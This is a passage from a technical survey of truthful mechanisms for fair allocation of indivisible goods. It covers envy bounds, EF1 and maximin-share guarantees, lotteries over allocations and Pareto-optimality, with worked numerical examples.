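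Amanatidis and colleagues used their characterization to show that no truthful rule that allocates every good can do better, and they give the best fraction as 1/⌊m/2⌋, the same as for the maximin share. Markakis and Psomas had earlier proved an upper limit of 2/3. The formula 1/⌊m/2⌋ is exact for odd m. For even m the favourite-good rule does slightly better than the formula, because Hill's guarantee is then below the maximin share of an agent who values all goods equally. With four equal goods, Hill's guarantee is 0.4 and agent 1 gets 0.25, which is five eighths of the guarantee.

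In *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2004), Lipton, Markakis and colleagues showed that if truthfulness is not required, a cap of α on the value of each good guarantees an allocation in which no agent values another's bundle at more than α above her own. Their algorithm gives each good in turn to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, there must be a cycle of agents who each envy the next. Each agent in the cycle then takes the next one's bundle, and the algorithm repeats this until someone is unenvied.

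A rule that always minimises envy cannot be truthful, even with additive values. Lipton and colleagues prove this with two agents, two large goods a and b, and a hundred eggs worth 0.002 each. Agent 1 values a at 0.45 and b at 0.35, and agent 2 has the opposite values. An envy-free allocation gives agent 1 good a and between 25 and 75 eggs. Suppose she gets 50. She can claim that a is worth only 0.398 and b 0.402, so that she appears to need a and 51 eggs to reach one half. Giving her b instead would make agent 2 envious, so the rule has to give her a and at least 51 eggs. If agent 1 gets 74 or more eggs, agent 2 can gain by misreporting in the same way.

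The truthful rule in the same paper ignores the reports and gives each good to a random agent, independently of the others. The analysis looks at how much more one agent values another's bundle than her own:

- Each good worth v adds v to this difference with probability 1/n, subtracts v with probability 1/n and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average difference is therefore 0.
- The variance is 2/n times the sum of the squared values. Since no good is worth more than α and the values add up to 1, it is at most 2α/n.
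- By Chebyshev's inequality, the difference reaches t with probability at most 2α/(nt²). There are fewer than n² ordered pairs of agents, so some agent's envy reaches t with probability at most 2αn/t².

If t = 2√α · n^(1/2+δ) for any δ > 0, the largest envy is below t with probability at least 1 − n^(−2δ). With ten agents, δ = 1/2 and goods worth at most 0.0001 each, the largest envy is below 0.2 with probability at least 90 percent. This bound is twice an agent's proportional share of 0.1, whereas the non-truthful algorithm would keep envy to at most 0.0001.

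Caragiannis and co-authors improved the bound in 2009. Mossel and Tamuz state the new bound as a constant times α√(m ln n), again with high probability. For ten agents and 10,000 goods worth 0.0001 each, α√(m ln n) is about 0.015. Because the rule does not depend on the agents' reports, these bounds hold for their true values even if every agent lies.

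## Additive valuations with lotteries: limiting envy

The mechanisms in the last few sections work only for restricted valuations. Lotteries let a designer allow any additive valuations, provided that agents care only about their expected value. Without a lottery, no truthful rule that allocates every good can guarantee EF(+u, −v) for two agents with additive valuations, for any fixed u and v. Bu and Tao's truthful lotteries guarantee EF1 for two agents and EF(+1, −1) for three. For more agents, the u and v they need grow with the number of agents but do not depend on the number of goods.

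### From probabilities to allocations

The methods behind these results first choose a table of probabilities, then a lottery over whole goods that matches it. If agent i receives good g with probability x(i, g), her expected value under an additive valuation is the sum of x(i, g) · vᵢ(g) over all goods, so it doesn't depend on which goods tend to arrive together. Babaioff and colleagues (2026) conclude that a lottery over whole goods is truthful in expectation exactly when its table is a truthful way of dividing goods that can be cut.

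This fails without additivity. Suppose two agents share two goods, and agent 1 values either good at 1 and both together also at 1. One lottery gives both goods to the winner of a coin toss. Another gives each agent one good and uses a coin toss to decide which. Both have the same table, in which every probability is 1/2, but agent 1 expects 1/2 from the first lottery and 1 from the second. If the reports affect which lottery the rule uses, she may gain by lying even though the table never changes.

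Truthful rules can also exist when bundles must respect publicly known limits. Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam (2026), in *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints*, study divisible goods with sizes and agents with size budgets. They give a truthful rule for two agents under which neither envies any bundle that fits her budget, and another truthful rule that is Pareto-optimal. They also prove that no truthful rule is always both envy-free and Pareto-optimal, even without budgets.

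For indivisible goods, the second step of the method can fail. If the table gives everything to agent 1, the only matching lottery always gives her everything. Bu and Tao call a table EF1-realizable if some lottery over EF1 allocations has exactly the table's probabilities.

Some known rules always produce EF1-realizable tables but are not truthful. Under the probabilistic serial rule, proposed by Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin in 2001, all agents "eat" goods at the same speed. Each starts with her favourite and moves on to her next choice when it is gone, and the share of a good that she eats is her probability of receiving it. Suppose two agents have these values:

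| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

If both are honest, agent 1 eats all of a, agent 2 eats all of b, and they share c, so agent 1 expects 10.5. If agent 1 claims to like b best, each agent eats half of b. Because agent 2 prefers c to a, agent 1 can then eat all of a while agent 2 eats c. Her expected value rises to 4.5 + 10 = 14.5.

Equal division, by contrast, gives every agent each good with probability 1/n. It is truthful because it does not depend on the reports, but its table may not be EF1-realizable.

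### Two agents: one split and a coin toss

For two agents, Maria Kyropoulou and co-authors proved that the goods can always be split into bundles X and Y so that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets X. A fair coin toss then decides who gets X, so each agent receives each good with probability 1/2.

One way to find such a split is to let each agent pair the goods in order of her own ranking: her two best goods, then the next two, and so on. If the number of goods is odd, we first add a worthless one. We then draw a line between the two goods in each pair. Each good has one line from each agent, so the lines form closed loops that alternate between the two agents' pairs. Each loop therefore has an even number of goods, and putting the goods around it alternately in X and Y separates every pair.

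Each bundle then contains one good from each of an agent's pairs. Her good from each pair is worth at least as much to her as the other agent's good from the next pair. Removing the other agent's good from her first pair therefore eliminates any envy she has.

Consider these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Agent 1 pairs a with b and c with d, while agent 2 pairs b with c and d with a. These pairs form a loop, and taking alternate items around it gives X = {a, c} and Y = {b, d}. Agent 1 values X at 12 and Y at 10, while agent 2 values X at 10 and Y at 13. With probability 1/2, agent 1 gets Y and agent 2 gets X, although each would prefer the other's bundle.

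The coin toss is truthful only because each agent keeps the bundle it assigns her, even when both would prefer to trade. If the rule let them swap in that case, an honest agent 1 would always end up with X, worth 12 to her. But she could report values of 10, 2, 3 and 1 for a, b, c and d. Her pairs would then be {a, c} and {b, d}, and the split would be {a, b} and {c, d}. Agent 2 values these bundles at 11 and 12, so she would agree to swap whenever the coin gave her {a, b}. Agent 1 would then always end up with {a, b}, worth 19 to her.

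### Three agents: equal division fails

With three agents, equal division is no longer always compatible with EF1. Bu and Tao prove this with four goods:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that some lottery over EF1 allocations gives every agent each good with probability 1/3.

1. Agent 1 must always get at least one of a, c and d. Otherwise she has at most b, worth 1, and someone else holds two of the three. Removing one of the two leaves a good worth at least 2 to her, which violates EF1.
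2. She gets 3 × 1/3 = 1 of these three goods on average. Since she never gets none, she always gets exactly one. For the same reason, agent 2 always gets exactly one of b, c and d, and agent 3 exactly one of a, b and c.
3. Sometimes agent 3 gets c, so she gets neither a nor b. She cannot also get d, because agents 1 and 2 would then have only a and b between them, and agent 1 would hold at most 3 against two goods worth 4 each.
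4. So d goes to agent 1 or agent 2. The instance stays the same if agents 1 and 2 trade places along with goods a and b, so let agent 1 get d. She cannot also get a, which therefore goes to agent 2.
5. Agent 2 still needs exactly one of b, c and d, and only b is left. She now holds a and b, each worth 4 to agent 3, who holds only c, worth 2. Removing one good does not end agent 3's envy, so the allocation is not EF1.

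The instance has EF1 allocations, such as the one where agent 1 takes c, agent 2 takes d, and agent 3 takes a and b. But the three agents can't take these bundles equally often, because agent 3 needs a or b more than the others do. If the designer rotates the bundles {c}, {d} and {a, b} among the agents, equal division holds, but two times out of three agent 3 gets only c or d while someone else has both of her favourites. EF(+1, −1) allows this because agent 3 may add one of the two goods worth 4 to her own bundle and remove one from the other agent's, which leaves her with at least 5 against 4.

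### A truthful rule for three agents

Whether equal division always allows EF(+1, −1) for three agents is an open question. Bu and Tao reach this guarantee with a table that depends on some of the reports. They use agent 3's ranking to divide the goods into her best three, her next three, and so on, adding worthless goods if needed. She gets a third of every good whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie about her ranking.

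Agents 1 and 2 then influence how each group is divided. If they have different favourites in the group, a for agent 1 and b for agent 2, the probabilities are as follows:

| Good | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| b | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If both strictly prefer the same good to the other two, the group is contested and everyone gets a third of everything.

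Compared with equal division, agent 1 gains a third of a and gives up a third of b, so her expected value changes by (v₁(a) − v₁(b))/3. She cannot change agent 2's reported favourite, so she does best when the good she gains is her true favourite. If the group is contested, she could make it uncontested by naming another good, but she would then give up a third of her favourite for a third of a good she likes less.

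Ties need more care because the rule must choose which good counts as an agent's favourite. Say agent 1 values a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0, while agent 2 likes b and c equally and a less. Suppose the rule breaks agent 2's tie alphabetically, skipping any good that agent 1 has named. If agent 1 honestly names a, agent 2's favourite is b, and agent 1 expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. If she names b, agent 2's favourite becomes c, and agent 1 expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3. She gains by lying because she then gives up c, which is worthless to her, instead of b.

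The actual rule breaks an agent's ties in the other agent's favour. Here, once agent 1 names a, the rule treats c as agent 2's favourite, because agent 1 values c less than b. Agent 1's expected value from reporting honestly is then 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3. Agent 2 loses nothing, because she values b and c equally.

### Turning the table into allocations

The lottery mostly gives each agent one good from every group. The allocation is then EF1 for agent 3 by the same comparison as with pairs, since she values each of her goods at least as much as any good in the next group.

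For uncontested groups, the table is an equal mixture of three deals:

- agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c;
- agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets b;
- agent 1 gets c, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets a.

Agent 1's envy can grow only from the deal that gives her c, and by at most v₁(a) − v₁(c). Each agent sorts the uncontested groups by her own version of this difference and splits them, in order, into batches of three. A colouring argument like the one for pairs assigns the deals so that every deal occurs once in each batch of either agent. Agent 1's loss in each batch after the first is then at most her gain in the batch before, and removing one good from the envied bundle cancels her loss in the first batch. The uncontested groups on their own therefore satisfy EF1. Rotating the deals gives each group every deal with probability 1/3.

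For contested groups, Bu and Tao look for three bundles that agents 1 and 2 both consider nearly equal, so that any agent can receive any of them. They first allow goods to be cut, and use linear programming to find a bundle that contains one unit from every group, is worth exactly a third of the total to both agents, and cuts goods in at most two groups. Rounding the cut goods, sometimes after moving to a neighbouring solution, changes each agent's value for the bundle by at most two thirds of the value of a single good. They then use a pairing argument to split the remaining two goods in each group between two further bundles. Every assignment of the three bundles to the agents satisfies EF(+1, −1).

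Without coordination, the two parts' allowances would add up to EF(+1, −2). The lottery coordinates the parts to avoid the second removal. When an agent needs both an addition and a removal to eliminate her envy of another agent's bundle from the contested groups, the deals in the uncontested groups leave her with no envy toward that agent. In one case the lottery must also move a single good between agents 1 and 2, which weakens agent 3's guarantee from EF1 to EF(+1, −1).

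The rule does not achieve EF1 on the four-good instance. Agent 3's first group is {a, b, c}, in which agents 1 and 2 both prefer c, and the second is d with two worthless goods. Both groups are contested, so the table again divides every good equally among the agents.

### Any number of agents

For n agents, Bu and Tao prove that equal division can always be turned into a lottery over EF(+(n−1)², −(n−1)) allocations. The proof starts from a result by Paul Goldberg and co-authors, who show how to divide the goods into n bundles, cutting some goods, so that every agent values every bundle at exactly 1/n of the total.

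1. Splitting every good equally meets this condition but cuts all of them. Linear programming finds a division that cuts at most n(n − 1) goods. The unknowns are the shares of each good in each bundle. There are m equations that make the shares of each good add up to 1. Another n(n − 1) fix every agent's value for all bundles but the last, whose value then follows. A corner solution has at most as many positive unknowns as there are equations, which is m + n(n − 1). Since every good needs at least one positive share, at most n(n − 1) goods have more than one.
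2. Put the cut goods back together and give each bundle at most n − 1 of them. This is possible because there are n bundles.
3. Hand out the bundles in random order, so that each agent gets each good with probability 1/n.

Any agent's envy of another bundle disappears if she adds to her own bundle the cut goods that went to other bundles and removes the cut goods from the bundle she envies. She adds at most (n − 1)² goods, and her bundle then contains everything it had a share of before step 2, so it is worth at least 1/n of the total to her. She removes at most n − 1 goods, and what remains of the other bundle is worth at most 1/n of the total to her.

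The guarantee is EF(+4, −2) for three agents, which is weaker than that of the rule based on groups of three, and EF(+81, −9) for ten. With ten agents and at most 81 goods, every allocation satisfies it, because an agent could add every good she does not have. The guarantee is useful for large instances, because the allowance for ten agents is still 90 goods when there are a million.

### Why envy is harder to control than shares

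Equal division also yields lotteries under which every agent gets her proportional share up to one good, and the proof is much simpler. This guarantee concerns only an agent's own bundle, so the designer can meet it by limiting how many of her top t goods she receives, for every t, to the expected number rounded up or down. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) explain in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* why these limits can always be met together. The constraints form two families, the limits on top goods and the conditions that each good goes to exactly one agent. An agent's sets of top goods are nested, while limits for different agents cover different entries of the table, as do conditions for different goods. When the sets within each of two families are either nested or disjoint, every corner solution consists of whole numbers. The table is then an average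 of allocations that meet all the limits. In each of them, an agent's value falls short of her expected value by at most the value of her best good.

These limits do not control who gets the other goods. In the four-good instance, agent 1 could get d, agent 2 could get a and b, and agent 3 could get c. Everyone has exactly one of her top three goods, as equal division requires, and all the other limits hold. Agent 3 would also reach her proportional share of 11/3 if a were added to her bundle. But the allocation is not EF1, because agent 2 holds both of agent 3's favourite goods.

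EF1 imposes one condition for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and each condition compares the two agents' bundles using the values of one of them. These conditions usually lack the nested structure, so a corner solution may split goods. The probabilistic serial rule is an exception because, when an agent starts eating a good, everything she likes better is gone and everyone has eaten the same amount so far. Limits on her own bundle are therefore enough to bound her envy, but the rule is not truthful.

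### The open case of three agents

The four-good instance rules out equal division but not other truthful tables. Rupert Freeman and co-authors found a family of truthful rules for divisible goods whose allocations depend on the reports, and Ma and colleagues use a simple rule from this family. Each agent names her n − 1 favourite goods. She starts with probability 1/n for every good, gains 1/n on each good she names, and loses 1/(n(n − 1)) on a good for each other agent who names it. Her report affects only the gain, which is largest when she names her true favourites. The rule is also envy-free ex ante.

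In the four-good instance, agents 1 and 2 name c and d, and agent 3 names a and b. The probabilities are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

This table is EF1-realizable. A coin toss decides which of agents 1 and 2 gets c and which gets d. With probability 1/3 agent 3 gets both a and b. Otherwise she gets one of them at random, and the other goes to agent 1 or agent 2 with equal probability. Every outcome is EF1.

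The rule may not do as well on other instances. When all three agents name the same two goods, it reduces to equal division. In this family of tables, no agent gets any good with probability above 2/n. Bu and Tao left open whether these tables are too close to equal division to be EF1-realizable in general.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have found a truthful EF1 lottery for three agents or proved that none exists. In September, Ma and colleagues still credited Bu and Tao with EF1 for only two agents. The limits that Babaioff and Frosh proved in November do not settle the question, because they concern the maximin share and EF1 requires a much smaller fraction of that share. For example, suppose agent 1 values two goods at 1 and three goods at 1/3, so her maximin share is 1. If she gets one small good and the other two agents each get one large good and one small one, the allocation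 is EF1 for her, although she has only a third of her maximin share.

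## Two possible values and three possible values: adding Pareto-optimality

Truthful lotteries for additive agents limit envy, but they can waste a lot of value. Suppose two agents share 200 goods. Agent 1 values the first hundred at 0.02 each and the other hundred at 1 each, and agent 2 has the opposite values. If each agent took the hundred goods she values more, she would get a value of 100. Under the coin toss between two balanced bundles, she gets each good with probability 1/2, so her expected value is only 51.

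Requiring Pareto-optimality would rule this out, but Halpern and colleagues cite Schummer's result that, for additive preferences, truthfulness and Pareto-optimality together lead to dictatorship. Lotteries do not help if the table of probabilities itself must be Pareto-optimal. Bu and Tao cite work by Takeshi Momi and by Rohan Garg and Alexandros Psomas, according to which any such truthful rule gives one agent everything she values.

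For binary values, the maximum Nash welfare (MNW) rule is truthful, EF1 and Pareto-optimal. Bu and Tao find a lottery that also has all three properties when every good is worth p or q to every agent, with p > q > 0. They also find a set of three values for which no such lottery exists.

### Why the MNW rule stops being truthful

Bu and Tao's example has two agents and six goods, each worth 2 or 1:

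| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both agents are honest, MNW gives agent 1 a and b and gives agent 2 the other four goods, so the product of their values is 4 × 4 = 16. Moving c to agent 1 would lower it to 5 × 3 = 15. But if agent 1 claims that c is worth 2, giving her c appears to raise the product to 6 × 3 = 18. She then gets a, b and c, and her true value rises from 4 to 5. The fractional version of the rule chooses the same allocations, so it is not truthful either.

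With binary values, an agent who falsely claims a good gains at most a worthless good. Here the good she falsely claims is still worth 1 to her, and she ends up with three goods instead of two.

### A rule that fixes the number of goods

Bu and Tao remove this incentive by giving every agent the same expected number of goods, L = m/n. If h of these are worth p to her on average, her expected value is qL + (p − q)h. She therefore cares only about h, the expected number of her high goods. The rule works as follows:

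1. Each agent marks the goods she values at p as high. An agent who values all goods equally counts as marking all of them, a convention that Li and colleagues spell out.
2. The rule treats goods as divisible and finds the allocation of marked goods that maximizes the product of the agents' numbers of high goods. Goods that nobody marked remain unallocated.
3. Any agent with more than L goods keeps only L of them.
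4. The rule distributes whatever is unallocated among the agents who have less than L, in proportion to how much each still lacks. It uses the same proportions for every good.

In the example, L is 3 and agent 2 counts as marking everything. Step 2 gives a and b to agent 1 and the other four goods to agent 2. Agent 2 must then give agent 1 one good's worth, for instance a quarter of each of her four. Agent 1 ends with a, b and a quarter of each of c, d, e and f, worth 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If agent 1 also marks c, step 2 gives each agent three goods, and agent 1 ends with a, b and c, again worth 5.

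Agent 2 pays for the repair. She gets goods worth 3, whereas MNW would give her 4 if both agents were honest.

### Why neither kind of lie pays

An agent with at least L high goods after step 2 ends up with only high goods, so she cannot do better. Suppose an honest agent has fewer than L.

One lie is to mark a low good as high. Suppose an agent who does this receives x goods in step 2, f of which are really low. If she drops the false marks, she gets between x − f and x goods in step 2, all of them truly high, because the binary rule is truthful. The pool of unallocated goods grows by at most f. Bu and Tao show that she then ends with at least as many high goods as she would by lying.

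The other possible lie is to hide a high good in the hope of receiving part of it from the pool. Suppose three agents share six goods, so L is 2:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | high | high | low | low | low | low |
| Agent 2 | high | low | low | low | low | low |
| Agent 3 | low | high | high | high | high | high |

If all agents report honestly, step 2 gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and the other four goods to agent 3. Agent 3 keeps two goods' worth, and agents 1 and 2 share the rest. Agent 1 ends up with one good it values highly.

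Now suppose agent 1 hides b. Agents 1 and 2 each get half of a, and agent 3 gets five goods, keeps two goods' worth and puts the rest in the pool. Agents 1 and 2 each still lack 1.5 goods, so each gets half of the pool. If all of b is in the pool, agent 1 ends with half of a and half of b, which is again one high good in total. If agent 3 instead gives up three fifths of each of her goods, agent 1 gets only 0.3 of b and ends with 0.8 high goods.

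An agent does not gain by hiding a good, because she has to share it with everyone else who lacks goods. To prove this in general, Bu and Tao consider a hypothetical rule that is given the list of goods an agent has hidden and puts as much of them as possible into the pool. An agent who cannot gain under this rule cannot gain under the real one either.

In the simplest case, the agent belongs to a group S whose members each get x high goods in step 2, fewer than anyone outside S. She hides δ goods that nobody else in S wants, and then gets only x′ goods in step 2. The members of S now hold at most x|S| − δ goods, so the pool must contain at least (L − x)|S| + δ to bring all of them up to L. She receives L − x′ from this pool, of which at most a fraction δ/((L − x)|S| + δ) consists of hidden goods. Her x′ goods plus these hidden goods never total more than x. In the example, the bound is 1/2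 + 1.5 × 1/3 = 1, which is what she gets by being honest.

### Pareto-optimality through prices

To prove that the table of probabilities is Pareto-optimal, Bu and Tao attach a price to each good and give each agent a budget equal to the total price of what she receives. If every agent receives only goods that give her the most value for money, the allocation is Pareto-optimal. Any bundle she likes better would cost more than her budget, and any bundle she likes equally well would cost at least as much as her budget. An allocation that helped someone and hurt nobody would therefore cost more than the total price of all the goods, which is impossible.

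In the example with six goods, a and b cost 2 each and the others cost 1 each. Agent 1 spends 5 and agent 2 spends 3. Every good gives agent 1 one unit of value per unit of money. Agent 2 gets the same from c, d, e and f, but only half as much from a and b, and she buys neither.

In general, a good costs p if some agent who gave up nothing in step 3 held part of it after step 2. All other goods cost q.

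- An agent who had to give something up ends with goods that she values at p and that cost q, the best possible ratio.
- Any other agent gets a ratio of at most 1. A good that she values at p cannot cost q, because the rule could then have increased the product in step 2 by moving some of it to her from an agent with more than L. She holds goods that she values at p and that cost p, and leftovers that she values at q and that cost q, so her ratio is 1 on everything she holds.

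### EF1 through simultaneous eating

The remaining step is to turn the probabilities into allocations of whole goods that satisfy EF1. This is possible for every outcome of the probabilistic serial rule, under which all agents eat their best remaining goods at the same speed. Bu and Tao show that their table is such an outcome.

Let each agent first eat the goods she received in step 2 and then her share of the pool. Everyone finishes at time L. We only need to check that no agent moves on to low goods while a good she considers high is still available. When an agent finishes her goods from step 2, everyone who received no more than she did has finished theirs too, so any marked goods that remain belong to agents who received more. If she considered any of these high, moving some of them to her in step 2 would have increased the product.

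Li and colleagues use a method by Haris Aziz to convert such tables into lotteries. In every outcome, any two agents receive numbers of goods that differ by at most one. The goods in each bundle can be numbered so that an agent values her own k-th good at least as much as the (k + 1)-th good in any other bundle. Removing the first good from another agent's bundle therefore ends any envy of that agent. The table is also envy-free.

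The whole lottery runs in polynomial time, a practical advantage over MNW on whole goods. Even approximating the maximum Nash welfare arbitrarily closely is computationally hard when goods have two possible values, according to *On Pareto-Optimal and Fair Allocations with Personalized Bi-Valued Utilities* (2025). Bu and Tao maximize a product only for divisible goods with binary marks, which is easy.

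When each chore costs each agent either p or q, Li and colleagues treat p + q minus the cost as the chore's value and run the same rule. Each agent does m/n chores on average, so maximizing her expected value is the same as minimizing her expected cost. The resulting lottery is truthful in expectation, envy-free and Pareto-optimal ex ante, and EF1 ex post.

### Why the two numbers must be the same for everyone

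The rule uses only the marks, so it would still be truthful and EF1 if each agent had her own pair of values, but it would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Suppose two agents share three goods, which agent 1 values at 10, 1 and 1 and agent 2 at 3, 2 and 2. Both mark only the first good, so each gets half of everything in expectation, which is worth 6 to agent 1 and 3.5 to agent 2. Both would be better off if agent 1 took the first good and agent 2 the other two, since they would then get 10 and 4.

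To find such improvements, a rule must consider how strongly each agent prefers her high goods, which gives agents something new to lie about. Barman and colleagues use such lies to prove that no truthful rule for divisible goods can always be both envy-free and Pareto-optimal, even with two agents and two goods. Suppose the first good makes up 90 percent of agent 1's total value and 60 percent of agent 2's. Pareto-optimality and envy-freeness then require agent 1 to get between 0.556 and 0.833 of the first good and none of the second.

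- If agent 1 claims that the first good makes up only 61 percent of her value, the rule must give her at least 0.819 of it.
- If agent 2 claims that it makes up 89 percent of hers, the rule must give agent 1 at most 0.562 of it.

Whatever share the rule chooses when both agents are honest, one of these lies benefits the agent who tells it. When all agents share the same two possible values, they cannot lie about the strength of their preferences in this way.

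### Three values and five instances

Bu and Tao prove that for two agents and the values 1, 0.02 and 0, no lottery can be truthful in expectation, Pareto-optimal ex post and EF(+u, −v) ex post, whatever u and v are. The proof uses 200(u + v) goods. For EF1 this means 200 goods, split into two halves of a hundred. The table shows what each agent thinks a good in each half is worth:

| Instance | Agent 1: first half | Agent 1: second half | Agent 2: first half | Agent 2: second half |
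|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Assume that a lottery with all three properties exists.

1. In instance 1, EF1 requires that each agent always gets exactly 50 goods from the first half.
2. In instance 2, Pareto-optimality gives agent 1 the whole second half, since agent 2 has no use for it. This is worth only 2 to her. She could get 50 by reporting as in instance 1, so she must still get at least 48 goods from the first half on average.
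3. In instance 3, agent 1 again gets the whole second half. She could report as in instance 2 and get at least 48 goods from the first half as well, so an honest report must get her at least as many. Agent 2 therefore gets at most 52 goods from the first half on average.
4. Instance 4 is instance 3 with the agents and the halves exchanged. By the same argument, agent 1 gets at most 52 goods from the second half on average.
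5. In instance 5, agent 2 also gets at most 52 goods from the first half. Otherwise she would gain in instance 3 by pretending to value the second half at 0.02. Likewise, agent 1 gets at most 52 goods from the second half, because of instance 4.

In instance 5, each agent wants all the goods in one half but gets, on average, at least 48 goods from the other half. The table of probabilities is therefore not Pareto-optimal.

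It remains to show that the individual outcomes cannot all be Pareto-optimal and EF1 either. If agent 2 holds a good from the second half while agent 1 holds one from the first, both gain by swapping them. So if every outcome is Pareto-optimal, agent 2 gets the whole first half whenever she gets anything from the second. She gets at least 48 goods from the second half on average and never more than 100, so this happens with probability at least 0.48. These outcomes contribute at least 48 to her average from the first half, which is at most 52. In the remaining outcomes, she therefore gets fewer than 8 goods from the first half on average, and none from the second. In at least one of them she has at most 7 goods, while agent 1 has at least 93 goods that agent 2 values at 1. Agent 2 would still envy agent 1 after one good is removed, so this outcome is not EF1.

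The argument requires the third value in instance 2, where agent 1 must value the second half at slightly more than zero and agent 2 values it at zero.

- With only the values 1 and 0, agent 1 would have to value the second half at 1. Receiving it would then make up for losing the entire first half, so truthfulness would not guarantee her any goods from the first half.
- With only the values 1 and 0.02, agent 2 would also value the second half a little, and Pareto-optimality would no longer give all of it to agent 1.

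Instance 5 contains only the values 1 and 0.02. If agents may report only these two values, Bu and Tao's rule gives each agent the half she likes.

The theorem does not rule out truthful and EF1 lotteries for three values. The coin toss for two agents is one, but it is not Pareto-optimal. The theorem proves that this problem arises for one set of three values, not for every set, but one is enough to rule out a general rule for tri-valued or unrestricted additive valuations.

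### The same boundary without incentives

MNW's guarantees also break down when the number of possible values rises from two to three, even if all agents are honest. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) compares these guarantees across classes of additive valuations. In its table, an EFX guarantee of α means that each agent values their own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. The groupwise maximin share applies the maximin share to every subgroup of agents and the goods they hold.

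| Possible values | EFX | Groupwise maximin share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two positive numbers, the same for all agents | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two positive numbers for each agent | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three numbers | 0 | 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) |

With 13 agents and three values, the last guarantee is only 1/4. The EFX guarantee can fail with as few as three goods. Suppose agent 1 values them at 10, 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 10, 0 and 1. MNW gives one agent the first good and the good that only she wants, and gives the other agent a good worth 1, for a product of 11 × 1 = 11. Even if we remove the good that the other agent does not want from the larger bundle, she still values what remains at 10. The example also works if we replace 10 with any larger number.

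For binary values, MNW matches leximin, the rule that maximizes the smallest value any agent receives, then the second smallest, and so on. The two rules differ when goods are worth k or 1. Lin and colleagues find that leximin then guarantees only a 1/k approximation of EFX, while MNW still satisfies EFX exactly.

### Can a deterministic rule do the same?

Bu and Tao conjecture that no deterministic truthful rule is EF1 and Pareto-optimal for all instances with two possible values. MNW is such a rule when q is 0, but it stays truthful only by discarding the goods nobody wants. When low goods have some value, discarding them violates Pareto-optimality. The lottery can divide the chance of getting each leftover good among all the agents who lack goods, whereas a deterministic rule must give the good to a single agent.

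A deterministic rule exists when the two values are close together and there are few goods. Suppose three agents share nine goods, and each agent values each good at 6 or 5. Any five goods are then worth more than any four. The rule starts with all allocations that give each agent three goods. Agent 1 keeps only those that give her the most goods she values at 6. Agent 2 then does the same with the allocations that remain, followed by agent 3.

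- Nobody can gain by lying, because an agent's report does not affect which allocations she can choose from.
- The result is Pareto-optimal. No agent would accept fewer than three goods, so any improvement would also give everyone three, and the first agent to gain from it would have chosen it.
- It is EF1, because an agent's three goods are worth at least 15 to her and any two goods are worth at most 12.

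This does not refute the conjecture, since for any fixed p and q the method stops working once there are enough goods.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

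## Additive valuations with lotteries: guaranteeing a fraction of the maximin share

When agents can have any additive valuations, no truthful lottery can always combine Pareto-optimality with a fixed limit on envy, and the known limits on envy loosen as the number of agents grows. Truthful lotteries do better on the maximin share. With two agents and m goods, a deterministic truthful rule that allocates all the goods can guarantee each agent only 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their maximin share, which approaches zero as m grows. A truthful lottery published in September 2026 gives every agent at least a sixth of their maximin share in every outcome, for any number of agents and goods.

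### Equal division and its limit

Bu and Tao show that the equal-division lottery that satisfies PROP1 also guarantees each agent 1/n of her maximin share in every outcome. The lottery gives each agent exactly one of her best n goods, exactly one of her next n, and so on. Her good from the first group ranks n-th or better, so it is worth at least as much as each good ranked n to 2n − 1. Likewise, her good from the second group is worth at least as much as each good ranked 2n to 3n − 1, and so on. Her bundle is therefore worth at least 1/n of the total value of all goods except her n − 1 best. In any division into n piles, some pile contains none of those n − 1 goods, so her maximin share is at most the total value of the other goods.

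Equal division cannot do better. Suppose three agents share five goods:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1's maximin share is 3, because she can put a, b and {c, d, e} in separate piles. Under equal division she gets only 2/3 of a good from {a, b} on average, so she sometimes gets neither. When that happens, her value is at most 1, a third of her share, because agents 2 and 3 each need one of c, d and e. With n agents, n − 1 large goods and n small ones, the same argument gives 1/n.

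In a 2026 paper on truthful lotteries, Babaioff and colleagues extend the argument to any rule that gives some agent each good with probability at most 1/n, whatever the reports. This includes Bu and Tao's rule for three agents, which always gives agent 3 each good with probability 1/3.

### Unit quotas in rotating order

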